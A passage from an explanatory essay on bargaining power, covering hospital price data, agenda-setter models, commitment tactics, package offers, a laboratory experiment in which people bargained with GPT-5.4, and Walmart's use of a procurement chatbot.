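where $\delta_B$ and $\delta_S$ measure how well the buyer and the supplier can hold out. Suppose the hospital's value is 0.9. A tough supplier with 0.95 would get 66% of the surplus, and a weak one with 0.8 only 29%. The hospital can't tell which kind it is facing. If it is pessimistic enough, it offers 66% to both, and the weak supplier happily accepts. Other hospitals' prices can show that this supplier has settled for less elsewhere.

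The study's main sample was 508 facilities, nearly all hospitals, that bought coronary stents between 2009 and 2014. Stents are small tubes that keep arteries open, and they cost $1,615 each on average. Hospitals joined the service at different times, and each handed over a year of earlier purchase records when it joined. Grennan and Swanson could therefore compare price changes at hospitals that had just joined with changes over the same months at hospitals that joined earlier or later. They ranked hospitals by how much each had been paying for a given brand.

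| Purchases, by price and volume before joining | Change in price per stent |
|---|---|
| All | −$3 (could be chance) |
| Highest-priced fifth | −$27 |
| Highest-priced fifth, lower volume | −$17 |
| Highest-priced fifth, high volume | −$71 |
| Highest-priced fifth, only months with a renegotiation | −$76 |

Hospitals that were already paying low or middling prices gained nothing measurable, as one would expect if the data mainly helped buyers who had been too pessimistic. Contracts also delayed savings, because hospitals renegotiated in only about 9% of months and many kept paying the old price long after learning it was high. Prices therefore fell much more in months with a renegotiation.

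The hospitals saved money by bargaining better, without changing how many stents they bought. Some high prices are just bad luck and tend to come down by themselves, but prices in the top fifth were not falling in the six months before hospitals joined. The lowest prices also did not rise afterwards, as they should have if every price had been drifting back to the average.

The data might also have lowered prices by letting managers check up on their own negotiators. Grennan and Swanson used new brands of stent to separate the two explanations. For the first few months after a brand appeared, the service had no useful prices for it, although negotiators knew that their bosses would see some later. If negotiators feared being compared, prices should have fallen straight away. In the highest-priced fifth, a clear saving of about $30 appeared only once other hospitals' prices were available.

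The researchers then extended the analysis to 52 types of product. Hospitals that had been paying high prices and buying in volume saved an average of 3.9% on products that doctors choose, such as stents and artificial hips, and 1.6% on commodities such as gloves. For hospitals that had been paying the least for the products doctors choose, prices rose by 1.4%, possibly because suppliers became reluctant to offer low prices that other customers could see. A different estimation method showed a fall of 0.7% instead, so the rise may not be real.

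### Trading without equal knowledge

Price data help when many people buy the same thing, but they are little use to someone buying a company whose drilling results only the owner has seen. The Program on Negotiation's *What is the Winner's Curse?* recommends talking face to face, because the less informed side can learn from the conversation. How much the buyer learns depends on the seller's honesty, and the buyer may be unable to check much of the sales pitch.

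An inspection is safer, even if it only rules out the worst cases. Charness and Levin also ran their card task with values from 20 to 119 instead of 0 to 99. In that version, a winning bid of 40 gets a card worth 30 on average, which pays the bidder 45, for a profit of 5. Any bid between 20 and 60 makes money on average, even though the bidder still can't tell the cards apart.

The buyer can also offer a contingent contract, in which the price depends on what later comes to light, so he doesn't need to know as much as the owner when they sign. Suppose he offers to pay $1.25v$ once the drilling results are public. He and the owner then each gain $0.25v$ whatever the result. Every owner has reason to accept, and the two sides split an average surplus of 25, which no fixed price could secure.

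He should be careful about offering cash as an alternative. If owners can choose between $1.25v$ later and 60 now, those with $v$ below 48 will take the cash. On average, their companies are worth 36 to him, so he loses 24 per purchase. An owner who turns down a contingent price and insists on cash may need the money, but she may also know that her company is worth little.

The contract has to use a measure that both sides can verify and neither can easily manipulate. The number of barrels found is a better basis than next year's profit, which the buyer will control once he runs the company. Drafting such terms takes skill, and a more capable seller may be better at finding loopholes.

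A warranty works in a similar way but covers only bad outcomes. Suppose the buyer pays 60 and the owner promises to refund the difference if the company is worth less than 60 to the buyer. The buyer then breaks even when $v$ is below 40 and makes 15 on average when it is between 40 and 60. Counting refusals as zero, the same bid now earns 3 on average instead of losing 9. Owners of poor companies will still sign, since even after the refund they receive more than the company was worth to them. For a house, the equivalent is a seller's promise to pay for any leak in the first year. The promise costs her little if the roof is sound, but it is worth nothing to the buyer if she has spent the money or can't be found.

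If the seller refuses all such terms, the buyer can decline to trade. In "Acquiring a Company" he loses nothing by declining, because a buyer who makes no deal ends up with zero. Declining is harder for a buyer who also has a poor outside option. Suppose his own business will lose 20 without the takeover. A bid of 40 has a 40% chance of success and loses 10 on average when it succeeds. Including the 20 he loses if the bid fails, his expected loss is 16, which is better than the certain loss of 20 from not bidding. This is his best fixed-price bid, so even a buyer who fully understands the winner's curse would make it, expecting to overpay if the seller accepts.

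## Weaker parties that set the agenda

A buyer who badly needs a takeover overpays because going without it would be worse for him. A party that controls the agenda can put its counterpart in the same position, even if it is the weaker party. In many American school districts, residents vote on the school budget. The superintendent can't tax anyone, and a majority can reject his budget. But he writes the only proposal on the ballot, and the law determines what happens if it fails.

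### A budget that voters can only accept or refuse

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled this situation in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, using what is called the agenda-setter model. A setter who wants as much spending as possible makes one proposal. Voters choose between it and a fallback that the setter can't change.

Suppose a typical voter wants spending of 10, a failed proposal leaves it at 4, and she minds overspending exactly as much as underspending. The fallback is 6 below what she wants. A budget of 16 is 6 above it, which is no worse, so she will vote for anything up to 16. If she wants $v$ and the fallback $r$ is lower than that, the highest budget she will approve is

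$$v + (v - r) = 2v - r$$

| Fallback | Spending after the vote | Setter's gain from proposing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 |

If the fallback is 10, the voter already has what she wants and refuses any increase, so the setter gains nothing from the right to propose. If the fallback is 13, she would like a cut, but the setter is the only one who can propose it and never will.

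Voters can therefore lose by insisting on approving every dollar. The budget ends up at 12 if the superintendent may spend 8 without a vote, but at 20 if he may spend nothing without one, because the alternative is then no schools. Romer and Rosenthal warned that "zero-base budgeting", a reform then before Congress that would have made federal programs justify their budgets from scratch, might strengthen the agencies for the same reason.

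Like the house buyer who may not make offers, the voter gains nothing by understanding all this, but she would benefit from the right to put 10 on the ballot herself.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was a good place to test the model. The law let each district raise what it had spent in 1916, plus 6% a year, without a vote. Districts that had spent little in 1916 therefore had a very low fallback half a century later, sometimes zero, and no current official could change it.

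Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts just below that line proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, after allowing for incomes, local tax costs and the number of schoolchildren per family. The threat of closure was real, since failed votes had closed schools in some districts for several months.

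Superintendents seem to have asked for about as much as voters would approve. The average first proposal was $957 per student and got 53.5% of the vote. A budget close to what the typical voter wanted should have won far more easily, since the alternative was closed schools. Asking for $50 per student too much would have cut the expected yes vote to an estimated 44.6%.

The first proposal failed in 42 of the districts. Sixteen put the same budget to a second vote, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. Yet 25 of the 42 won on the second attempt, 13 on the third and the last four on the fourth. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters turned out, and some opponents changed their minds, as the school closings drew nearer.

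Voters were also badly informed, and behaved as if state aid, which averaged $229 per student, did not exist. This let superintendents add the aid to their budgets instead of using it to reduce local taxes, which raised proposals by roughly 30%. Ignoring the aid also made the fallback look worse to voters than it was. Better-informed voters could therefore have reduced the superintendents' success.

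Districts with a low base in 1916 may have differed from the others in ways that the researchers couldn't measure. A later change in the law provides a better test. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon set the fallback at no less than the previous year's spending, without adjusting for inflation. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The model predicts this effect when the fallback moves closer to what voters want.

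Agenda setters don't always exploit their power over voters. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) found that among 544 New York districts, large ones behaved more as the model assumes, while small ones made proposals closer to what the typical voter wanted.

### The order of votes

With more than two options, the order of the votes can decide the result. Suppose three partners have to choose a city for their new office.

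| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Austin | Boston | Chicago |
| Ben | Boston | Chicago | Austin |
| Cal | Chicago | Austin | Boston |

Ann sets the agenda. She puts Boston against Chicago, and Boston wins with her vote and Ben's. She then puts Boston against Austin, and Austin wins with her vote and Cal's.

The plan fails if Ben looks ahead. He can see that Boston will lose to Austin, his last choice, so he votes for Chicago in the first round. Chicago then beats Austin, and Ann gets her own last choice. If her partners look ahead, Ann should start with Austin against Chicago. Cal will realize that Chicago would lose to Boston, which he likes least, and will vote for Austin. But if Cal simply votes for the city he prefers, Ann gets Boston, her second choice, so she needs to know how far ahead her partners think before she chooses the order.

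*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a large theoretical literature with a similar message. The agenda setter is close to a dictator if everyone votes for what they like best at each step, but has considerably less power if everyone votes strategically. That literature considered only one type of agenda. When the paper included every type that parliaments commonly use, it found that agendas had more influence even over strategic voters. Still, the power gained by controlling the order of votes depends on the other side's skill in a way that the power of the superintendent's take-it-or-leave-it proposal does not.

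### Small states and great powers

A small country that negotiates with a large one has no ballot law to protect it. Tufts Magazine describes a conference where two professors argued that negotiation skills would help poor countries deal with rich ones. The head of a large Indian university replied that "the lamb always gets eaten" when it negotiates with a lion.

Habeeb argues in *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* that a state's power over the issue at hand matters more in a particular negotiation than its overall power, which consists of its army and economy. Power over the issue depends on how committed each side is to a settlement, how good its alternatives are, and how far it can bring about the result it wants by itself. Two of Habeeb's cases are the Anglo-Icelandic "cod wars" and the talks over the Panama Canal.

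In the 1970s Iceland had a little over 200,000 people and no navy, only a small coast guard. It lived mainly from fish, and British trawlers were catching a lot of it. In 1972, without seeking Britain's agreement, Iceland declared that foreigners could no longer fish freely within 50 nautical miles of its coast, and it extended the limit to 200 miles in 1975. Its coast guard then cut the wires that held British trawlers' nets. Britain sent frigates, which could obstruct the coast guard, but trawlers still couldn't fish normally under escort. Iceland also put pressure on Britain's allies by threatening to close the NATO base at Keflavík, which was used to monitor Soviet submarines. The agreement of June 1976 allowed Britain only 24 trawlers at a time inside the 200 miles, for six months.

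In terms of the agenda-setter model, Iceland had changed the fallback. Without a deal, British crews now lost their nets instead of continuing to fish as before.

Panama started from a worse position. A 1903 treaty had given the United States control of the canal and the land around it forever, so the United States would keep both if talks failed. Panama couldn't take the canal, but events there could make it harder for the United States to keep. In January 1964, riots over flying the Panamanian flag in the Canal Zone left more than 20 people dead. Panama broke off diplomatic relations, and the United States agreed to discuss a new treaty. Panama's next government rejected the resulting drafts. In 1973 it hosted a meeting of the UN Security Council, where the United States had to veto a resolution in Panama's favor in front of the world's press. The 1977 treaties promised Panama the canal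 at the end of 1999, though the United States kept a permanent right to defend the canal's neutrality.

These stories are weaker evidence than the Oregon votes, because a small state that tried the same moves and failed is less likely to end up in a book. Ladha and colleagues counted the districts whose budgets failed as well as those whose budgets passed. Iceland also had unusual luck. Few weak countries have a base that the other side's main ally can't do without, and international opinion was already moving towards 200-mile limits. Britain declared one of its own in 1977.

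A second doubt is whether weak parties often get to set the agenda. The superintendent could propose only because the law let him. Where no rule sets who proposes, the stronger side usually does. According to *First Offers in Negotiations*, people with poor alternatives are less likely to make the first offer, and so are people in a weaker role, such as job candidates facing an employer.

International organizations can give weak states a similar position. *Weak Powers and Globalism* argues that developing countries can now use agenda setting, coalitions and links between issues effectively, partly because more negotiations follow agreed rules. An LSE article recounts how the United States accepted in 2001 that developing countries could override drug patents under certain conditions to protect public health, despite strong opposition from its own pharmaceutical industry. The agreement was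 reached at the World Trade Organization, which works by consensus. The United States wanted a new round of trade talks there, and the developing countries could hold up those talks by acting together. None of them could have done so in a separate negotiation with Washington.

### Tying one's own hands

The Panama treaties each needed 67 Senate votes and got 68. American negotiators could truthfully say that one more concession might sink the deal, which strengthened their position. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer who visibly cannot give way forces the other side to choose between conceding and getting nothing.

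Suppose the house buyer, whose limit is 500, signs a contract to give 200 to charity if he pays more than 330 for this house, and shows it to the seller. At a price of 340, he would gain 160 from the purchase and lose 200 to the charity, so he would rather walk away. The seller can then have 330 from him or 300 from her other bidder. A penalty of only 100 would be too small, because he would still come out 10 ahead at a price of 390, and she could hold out for that.

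The tactic fails if the seller doesn't learn of the contract in time, or if the charity would quietly release the buyer from it. It also fails if he has misjudged her position and she has a rival offer of 340. In the worst case, she has already bound herself not to sell for less than 450, so neither can concede and they lose a joint surplus of 200.

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested the idea with 288 people in Jena. In each of 16 rounds, a proposer and a responder who had not met before had €12 to divide. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In the basic version, the proposer suggested a split without knowing the smallest amount the responder would accept. In a second version, the responder first announced a minimum, which the software made binding. A purely selfish responder should announce €10, because the proposer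 can then get no more than the €2 he would get without a deal.

No responder asked for €10, and most announced a minimum of about half. By the last round, responders who could bind themselves to a minimum were still earning about €5.90, compared with €3.60 for those who could not. Proposers earned a little under €6 in both versions. Responders gained almost entirely from deals that would otherwise have failed, since a proposer who knows the minimum doesn't offer less.

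In a third version, both sides could commit at the same time, and the risk of a clash lowered responders' earnings in the early rounds. Their estimated earnings started at about €4, compared with about €4.70 when only they could commit. With experience, nearly everyone on both sides settled on half, and the difference disappeared.

The software made these commitments impossible to break, but commitments are rarely unbreakable outside a laboratory. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose how much backing down would cost them. Many chose a cost too low to hold them to their demand, and proposers conceded more to responders whose commitment was credible.

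### Several issues at once

A negotiator without a ballot law or a binding contract can still influence whether the two sides discuss the issues together or one at a time. In an experiment with 84 people in groups of four, Weingart and Brett (1993) found that groups that considered all the issues together were more likely to agree, and reached better agreements, than groups that took them one by one. In a second study, people who discussed everything together exchanged more information and understood the others' priorities better, which may explain the result.

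*Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) uses a theoretical example to show how a buyer can use package offers. With the example's numbers scaled up, the buyer values each of three items at 50. The items cost the seller 40, 90 and 40, so the buyer and seller should trade only the first and third, for a total surplus of 20. The buyer knows the total is 20 but not which items it comes from. If he wants half, he can offer 40 for any one item, 90 for any two and 140 for all three, which leaves him with 10 whichever offer the seller accepts.

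The seller gains nothing by selling one item for 40, loses 30 by selling all three, and gains 10 by selling the first and third for 90, so she picks the combination that creates the most value. The buyer doesn't have to learn her costs. If he could bid only on single items, he would have to guess which ones would create a surplus, and a bid of 40 would fail to buy any item that cost her 45.

In a laboratory experiment in Valencia, buyers and sellers traded up to three items with random values and costs. When both knew the total surplus, they agreed on 72% of the items with a small surplus if they could offer packages, and on 54% if they had to bargain item by item. The difference came entirely from negotiations in which more than one item was worth trading. Packages made no significant difference when the two sides knew either nothing or everything about each other's values.

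People didn't use packages as well as they could have, because they usually opened with offers on single items and turned to packages later. An early deal on one item uses up part of the surplus, and neither side then knows how much is left. Starting with the easy issue is common advice, but here it meant losing the information that made packages useful. Knowing more about the other side could also make agreement less likely. On items with a large surplus, people who knew nothing about the other side agreed 91% of the time, while those who knew everything agreed only 79%, partly because they fought over what was fair.

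Discussing many issues at once is hard to follow. *Structuring success* (2026) found in two experiments that sorting a long list of issues into smaller packages led to better joint results than discussing them all together. The benefit appeared only if the packages stayed open until the end, so that negotiators could still trade points between them.

A negotiator can also offer several complete packages at once, each worth the same to her, and let the other side choose. Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Making Several Offers in Business Negotiations* describes a software company that offered its clients a choice of $1 million due in 30 days, $1.5 million for the same software due in 120 days, or $1.35 million due in 30 days for an enhanced version. Customers liked the choice and profits rose, but there was no comparison group, so the rise could have had other causes. The packages also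 may not have been quite equal for the seller, because charging 50% more for a 90-day delay is a very good deal unless the seller is short of cash.

In *Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma*, Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments comparing a choice of equivalent packages with a single package offer. Offering a choice anchored the other side more strongly, got the offerer a better result, increased the joint gains and made the offerer seem more cooperative.

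The researchers give two main explanations, which may hold up differently against a more capable recipient. Recipients saw being offered a choice as a more sincere attempt to reach agreement, which strengthened the anchor. A recipient who knows the tactic may be less impressed. The joint gains rose because several packages are more likely than one to include a good starting point for the recipient. If each package had a 40% chance of suiting him, independently of the others, at least one of three would suit him 78% of the time. That advantage doesn't depend on how he feels about the person making the offers.

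The tactic does give away information. Suppose the house seller asks for 450 with completion in June, 440 with completion in March, or 465 with the furniture included. She learns what the buyer cares about from his choice. But if he realizes that the packages are worth the same to her, he also learns that moving the date to March is worth 10 to her and keeping the furniture is worth 15. He still doesn't know that she would sell for as little as 300, but a skilled buyer could use what he has learned to offer her exactly 15 for the furniture when he would have paid 30.

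## Proposing first to GPT-5.4 in an Osaka laboratory

The Oregon voters could only accept or refuse a budget, but the house seller and her buyer took turns making offers. Ariel Rubinstein analyzed this kind of game in 1982, and his analysis became the standard model of bargaining. Its players care only about money and can bargain for as long as they like, but both lose something each time an offer is refused.

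In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people play a short version of this game against a language model. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether proposing first still helps against an AI.

### The game and its solution

Two players divide 100 points. The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses it, she makes a counteroffer, and if he refuses that, he makes a final offer. If she refuses again, both get nothing. Points lose value at each stage, and they lose it faster for her. A point is worth 0.6 to him in the second stage and 0.36 in the third, but only 0.4 and 0.16 to her.

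The way to solve the game is to start at the end. In the third stage she gets nothing by refusing, so he can keep all 100 points, which are worth 36 to him. In the second stage she therefore has to offer him 60, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. She keeps 40, which are worth 16 to her. In the first stage he needs to offer only 16, and he keeps 84. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the fractions that each player retains after one refusal, the predicted opening offer is

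$$100\,\delta_2\,(1-\delta_1)$$

The first player gets 84 points because he moves first, makes the last offer, and loses less from delay. Solving some variants of the game in the same way shows how much these advantages matter.

| Version of the game | Predicted opening offer |
|---|---|
| As played in Osaka | 16 |
| The players' costs of delay swapped | 36 |
| No third stage, so the second player makes the last offer | 40 |
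| No limit on the number of stages, as in Rubinstein's model | 21 |

Real bargainers don't follow these predictions closely. The Osaka game copies one from *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining* (1989), in which Ochs and Roth found that the theory had little predictive power. First players got more than second players whether or not the theory predicted it. Second players who refused an offer often then proposed a split that would give them less than they had just turned down. For example, someone who refuses 35 and then asks for 60 in the second stage can get only 24 after discounting. Zwick and Mak explain in *Gaming with Fairness* that such people dislike being treated unfairly but are not necessarily trying to be fair themselves, and that both sides look for the smallest offer that will be acceptable.

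Fu and colleagues recruited 78 people at the University of Osaka in March 2026 and put 26 in each of three groups. People in the first group bargained with one another. Those in the second and third bargained with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, but the third group had a different payment rule. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules and then played ten rounds, drawing one of the two roles at random each time. One round, chosen at random, counted for money at 40 yen a point, so the players were dividing 4,000 yen. GPT-5.4 received the rules and an instruction to earn as many points as possible. It ran on its default settings and kept no memory of earlier rounds.

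### Opening offers

Human first players offered 41.7 points on average to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 rounds against people and in 9 of 130 against the AI. Hardly anyone offered close to the predicted 16 points. In all three groups, one person offered exactly 16 and one offered less. Offers fell by almost a point per round against both people and the AI, so the participants were still learning to ask for more when the session ended.

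When GPT-5.4 went first, it offered 40 in 128 of 130 rounds, 16 once and 64 once. The researchers later asked it for another 260 opening offers, this time with reasons. It offered 40 in about three quarters of them and 16 in a tenth. It had evidently identified its advantage and chose not to use all of it. In one typical explanation, it wrote that the other player should accept anything from 17 up, and that it was offering 40 to make acceptance attractive.

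An offer of 40 is also unusually safe. The second player can get at most 40 by refusing, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 to her in the second stage. A player who cares only about money therefore has no reason to refuse, however badly she misreads the rest of the game.

Other models behave very differently as proposers. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six in the ultimatum game, where one player makes a single offer and both get nothing if the other refuses it. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% on average, while Llama 3.2, a small Meta model, offered 67.9%. The instructions mattered as much as the model. They estimate that, with $10 to split, the larger Llama 3.3 offered about 92% when playing for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when advising a person.

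A large offer isn't necessarily strategic, either. A strategic proposer should give more when the other side can refuse than when it has no say. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), only five of the ten models tested did so. A person facing an unfamiliar AI can't assume that its first offer will be 40, or that the offer reveals much about its position.

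### What GPT-5.4 would accept

A second player who cared only about points would accept 17. GPT-5.4 refused 20 of the 117 offers below 50 that people in the second group made, or about one in six. To find out which offers it would accept, Fu and colleagues gave it every possible offer from 0 to 100, a hundred times each. When it refused, it usually proposed 60 for the human and 40 for itself. Accepting that counteroffer is worth 36 to the human, which makes it possible to estimate what each opening offer would earn.

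| Opening offer to GPT-5.4 | Accepted | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48 |
| 30 | 62% | 57 |
| 34 | 84% | 61 |
| 38 | 98% | 61 |

The best opening offer was therefore in the middle or upper thirties, close to the 38.2 that people offered. Someone who had worked out the theory and offered 16 would almost always have been refused and ended up with about 36.

GPT-5.4's counteroffers of 60 are exactly what the theory prescribes at that stage. Fu and colleagues describe them as generous, and they do look generous beside those of the human second players, who offered an average of 27 to people and 19 to the AI. GPT-5.4's refusal of the first offer is odder. When it turns down 30 and then asks for 40 in the second stage, it gives up 14 points, because those 40 are worth only 16. Refusing doesn't help it in later rounds either, since it keeps no memory from one round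 to the next. It may have learned a human norm about what offers are acceptable, and a model set to reason for longer might accept less.

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, studied how people behave towards an opponent that calculates perfectly. The players had $5 to divide in at most three rounds, and the theory predicted an opening offer of $1.25. People offered $2.11 to one another and $1.84 to computer opponents that they knew would play perfectly. These offers were 42% and 37% of the sum, close to the Osaka offers. After the researchers taught players to solve the game backward, the players offered the computers $1.22.

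*Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* attributes most of the gap between behavior and theory to limited calculation, and some of it to fairness. The researchers recorded which amounts people looked at on the screen. Without instruction, people didn't look at the later rounds in the order or for the length of time that working backward would require.

A weaker party who has the right to propose can take more from a perfectly calculating counterpart than from a human, but only if he can work out how much to ask for. Although the rules give him that right, he needs some skill to use it fully. People can acquire this skill quickly, as the trained players did. But even they couldn't take full advantage of the right to propose against untrained people, and offers in those games ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11.

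### What going first was worth

| Average result | Between people | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, when its earnings could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human first player's points | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Human second player's points | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| First player's share of the points earned | 57.5% | 62.4% | 61.5% |

In the second group, people earned about 20 points more when they went first than when they went second. Since the computer assigned the roles at random, differences in skill or temperament can't explain this. Facing an AI instead of a person mattered much less. It raised first players' earnings by 5 points and lowered second players' by 1.3, and the drop for second players disappears when Fu and colleagues control for personal characteristics and the round. GPT-5.4 also profited when it went first. People accepted 86% of its opening offers, and it then usually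 kept 60 points.

GPT-5.4 refused more opening offers than people did, 20 against 15, so even the 5-point gain doesn't mean it was a softer opponent. But its refusals did less damage. After 11 of the 15 refusals between people, neither side got anything. In the human pairs that did reach a deal, first players averaged about 56 points, the same as against the AI. A first player who misjudged GPT-5.4 could usually still get 36 points, while one who misjudged a person often got nothing from that round.

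The first player's higher share against the AI also comes partly from how the game discounts delayed agreements. A 60–40 split in the second stage is worth 36 points to him and 16 to the other player, so he gets 69% of the points earned, although both would have earned more by agreeing to the same split at the start.

### Fairness towards an AI

People may have offered less to GPT-5.4 because they expected it to accept less, or because they cared less about an opponent that would never spend its winnings. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) isolated the effect of the AI label by labelling each opponent as human or AI when all were human. In their online experiment, 2,234 Americans bargained in groups of three over 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split.

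Players offered about 0.7 points less to an opponent labeled AI, and in mixed groups those with the label earned 18% less per round. Other players left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the loss came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap barely changed over ten rounds with the same partners. The AI label alone can lead to lower offers, even when the labeled player is a person with the same interests and abilities as everyone else. The experiment doesn't show whether people thought an AI deserved less or expected it to settle for less.

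Participants in Osaka were, on average, about as ready to refuse unequal offers from GPT-5.4 as from people, accepting 86.0% of the AI's and 85.3% of those from people. In the last five rounds, however, they accepted the AI's unequal offers more readily than those from people. When bargaining with the AI, they also reported less anger and disappointment, and fewer said they had punished unfair offers.

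Previous studies have had mixed results. Fu and colleagues cite Borthakur and colleagues, who found that people in a repeated ultimatum game rejected bad offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a human. They also cite Erlei and colleagues, who found that many responders gave up money to avoid bargaining with an AI.

All 18 people in Osaka who refused GPT-5.4's opening offers made counteroffers that would have left them worse off than accepting, compared with 11 of the 15 who refused a person. This is weak evidence that people gave up more to punish the AI, because GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40. Any second-stage counteroffer that gave the other side something was worth less than 40 to the person making it, so almost anyone who refused the AI was bound to lose by it.

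### When the AI earns for someone else

Commercial AI negotiators work for a company or a customer, so refusing their offers can cost a person money. In the third Osaka group, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid for their own result. Otherwise they received what GPT-5.4 had earned in the same role against another participant. Anyone who refused the AI's offer might so be taking money from someone else in the experiment. This was not spelled out in the instructions, but 24 of the 26 participants later said they had known it.

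Human second players in this group accepted 97.6% of GPT-5.4's unequal offers, compared with 86.0% in the second group. The new payment rule halved the chance that a player's own points would count, so players could expect to lose less by refusing. That should have led to more refusals, so concern for the other participant is a more plausible explanation for the higher acceptance rate. Second players also earned 3.5 points more, largely because they made fewer refusals that lost them points.

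Human first players showed no such concern and offered the AI 38.3 points, almost the same as before. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first players' strong position outweighed any wish to be generous, while a second player could see directly that refusing would hurt someone. The effect shouldn't be exaggerated, since 15 of the 26 said the payment rule had not influenced their decisions much.

Godazgar and colleagues also told some groups that the AI players were independent and others that the AI players were acting for a human. Players labeled human had an advantage of £0.160 per round in the groups told the AI was independent and £0.148 in the other groups, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with the result for first players in Osaka, who didn't raise their offers either. It neither confirms nor contradicts the result for second players, because players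 in the online game moved around a grid of possible splits instead of accepting or refusing one offer at a time.

If the result for responders holds up, a company's AI may get unequal offers accepted more easily than an AI that earns for nobody. But in Osaka, the person a rejection could hurt was another participant in the same experiment, and people may have less sympathy for a large company.

### Who gets to go first

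The sample was small, with twenty-six people per group, all young and mostly regular users of ChatGPT. The bigger difficulty in applying the result to weak negotiators is that the first player in Osaka was also the more patient one, whereas a party with poor alternatives usually suffers more from delay than its counterpart. Such a party would have to offer a perfectly calculating opponent 36 instead of 16, although it would still get more than half.

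Human opponents may not react to patience in this way. Zwick and Mak describe experiments by Weg and colleagues in which each refusal shrank the pie by a different percentage for each side. Players who went first got the smallest share when they were the more patient ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. When each refusal cost the players fixed but unequal amounts, the results came close to the theory's predictions, and the player with the lower cost often took nearly everything.

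The option of walking away protected the weaker side. Weg and Zwick let players quit a game over $20, leaving both with nothing and still owing the costs of any delay. By the third game, a quarter of the stronger players who went first demanded at least $18 when nobody could quit, compared with at least $14 when quitting was possible. Weaker players quit in only 4 of 108 games. A purely calculating opponent would ignore the threat, because quitting never leaves a player better off. A weak party may therefore lose some protection against a more capable AI when the AI makes the offers, even though the same AI would be easier to exploit when responding to them.

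The Osaka game also removed most of the ways a capable negotiator could get around the rules. Both sides knew the size of the pie and each other's costs of delay, so neither could bluff about them. They exchanged only numbers, so GPT-5.4 could not argue for a different order of play. In free-form chat, speaking first gives nobody a protected right to propose. A computer gave the Osaka participants the first move, whereas a weak negotiator would normally have to get the other side to agree to it.

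## Suppliers and retailers negotiating with a company's chatbot

When a company has an AI negotiate with its suppliers or customers, the company usually decides who opens, which issues the two sides discuss and how much the AI may concede. The person on the other side is often already in a weak position, since a small supplier tends to need a large buyer more than the buyer needs the supplier.

### Walmart's smaller suppliers

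Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. According to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022), about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because using human buyers to negotiate would have cost more than it brought in. Walmart gave these negotiations to a chatbot from the software company Pactum.

The three-month pilot in Canada involved 89 suppliers of things that Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) quotes the results. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of suppliers, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

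Walmart has since used the chatbot in the United States, Chile and South Africa. *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from the supply chain trade association ASCM, reports that Walmart later reached agreements with 68% of suppliers and saved an average of 3%. Revilla and Saenz's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025) reports that by 2025 Walmart was using AI to settle replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert still approved the final agreement. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (July 2026) reported that Walmart, Maersk and the telecom company Vodafone were running AI negotiators at scale and that the terms were binding.

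Pactum's sales page *Capture savings your team could never reach* reports more than 50,000 negotiations with suppliers for over 50 companies, and more than $21 million in discounts. That comes to about $420 per negotiation, although some of the negotiations were about payment dates, not prices. Such small stakes probably explain why human buyers had left these suppliers alone.

These figures all measure what the buyer gained. If a supplier's profit is 5% of its sales, a 3% price cut takes more than half of that profit, so what the supplier gets in return matters a lot.

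### Who chooses the issues

The company sets most of the agenda before the chatbot contacts anyone. Walmart gives the tool its budget and needs, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*. Chain Store Age reports that Pactum's analysts begin each project by mapping a "value function", which in effect scores what different combinations of terms are worth to the company. The chatbot also has precise limits on what it may concede on terms such as payment and termination. Suppliers can make counteroffers, but mostly on issues the company has selected.

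In one of Pactum's illustrations, a supplier paid 30 days after invoicing can choose from three ways to move to a longer payment period. It picks 75 days and an invitation to bid whenever the company is looking for suppliers. All three options lengthen the wait, so the supplier chooses only what it gets in exchange.

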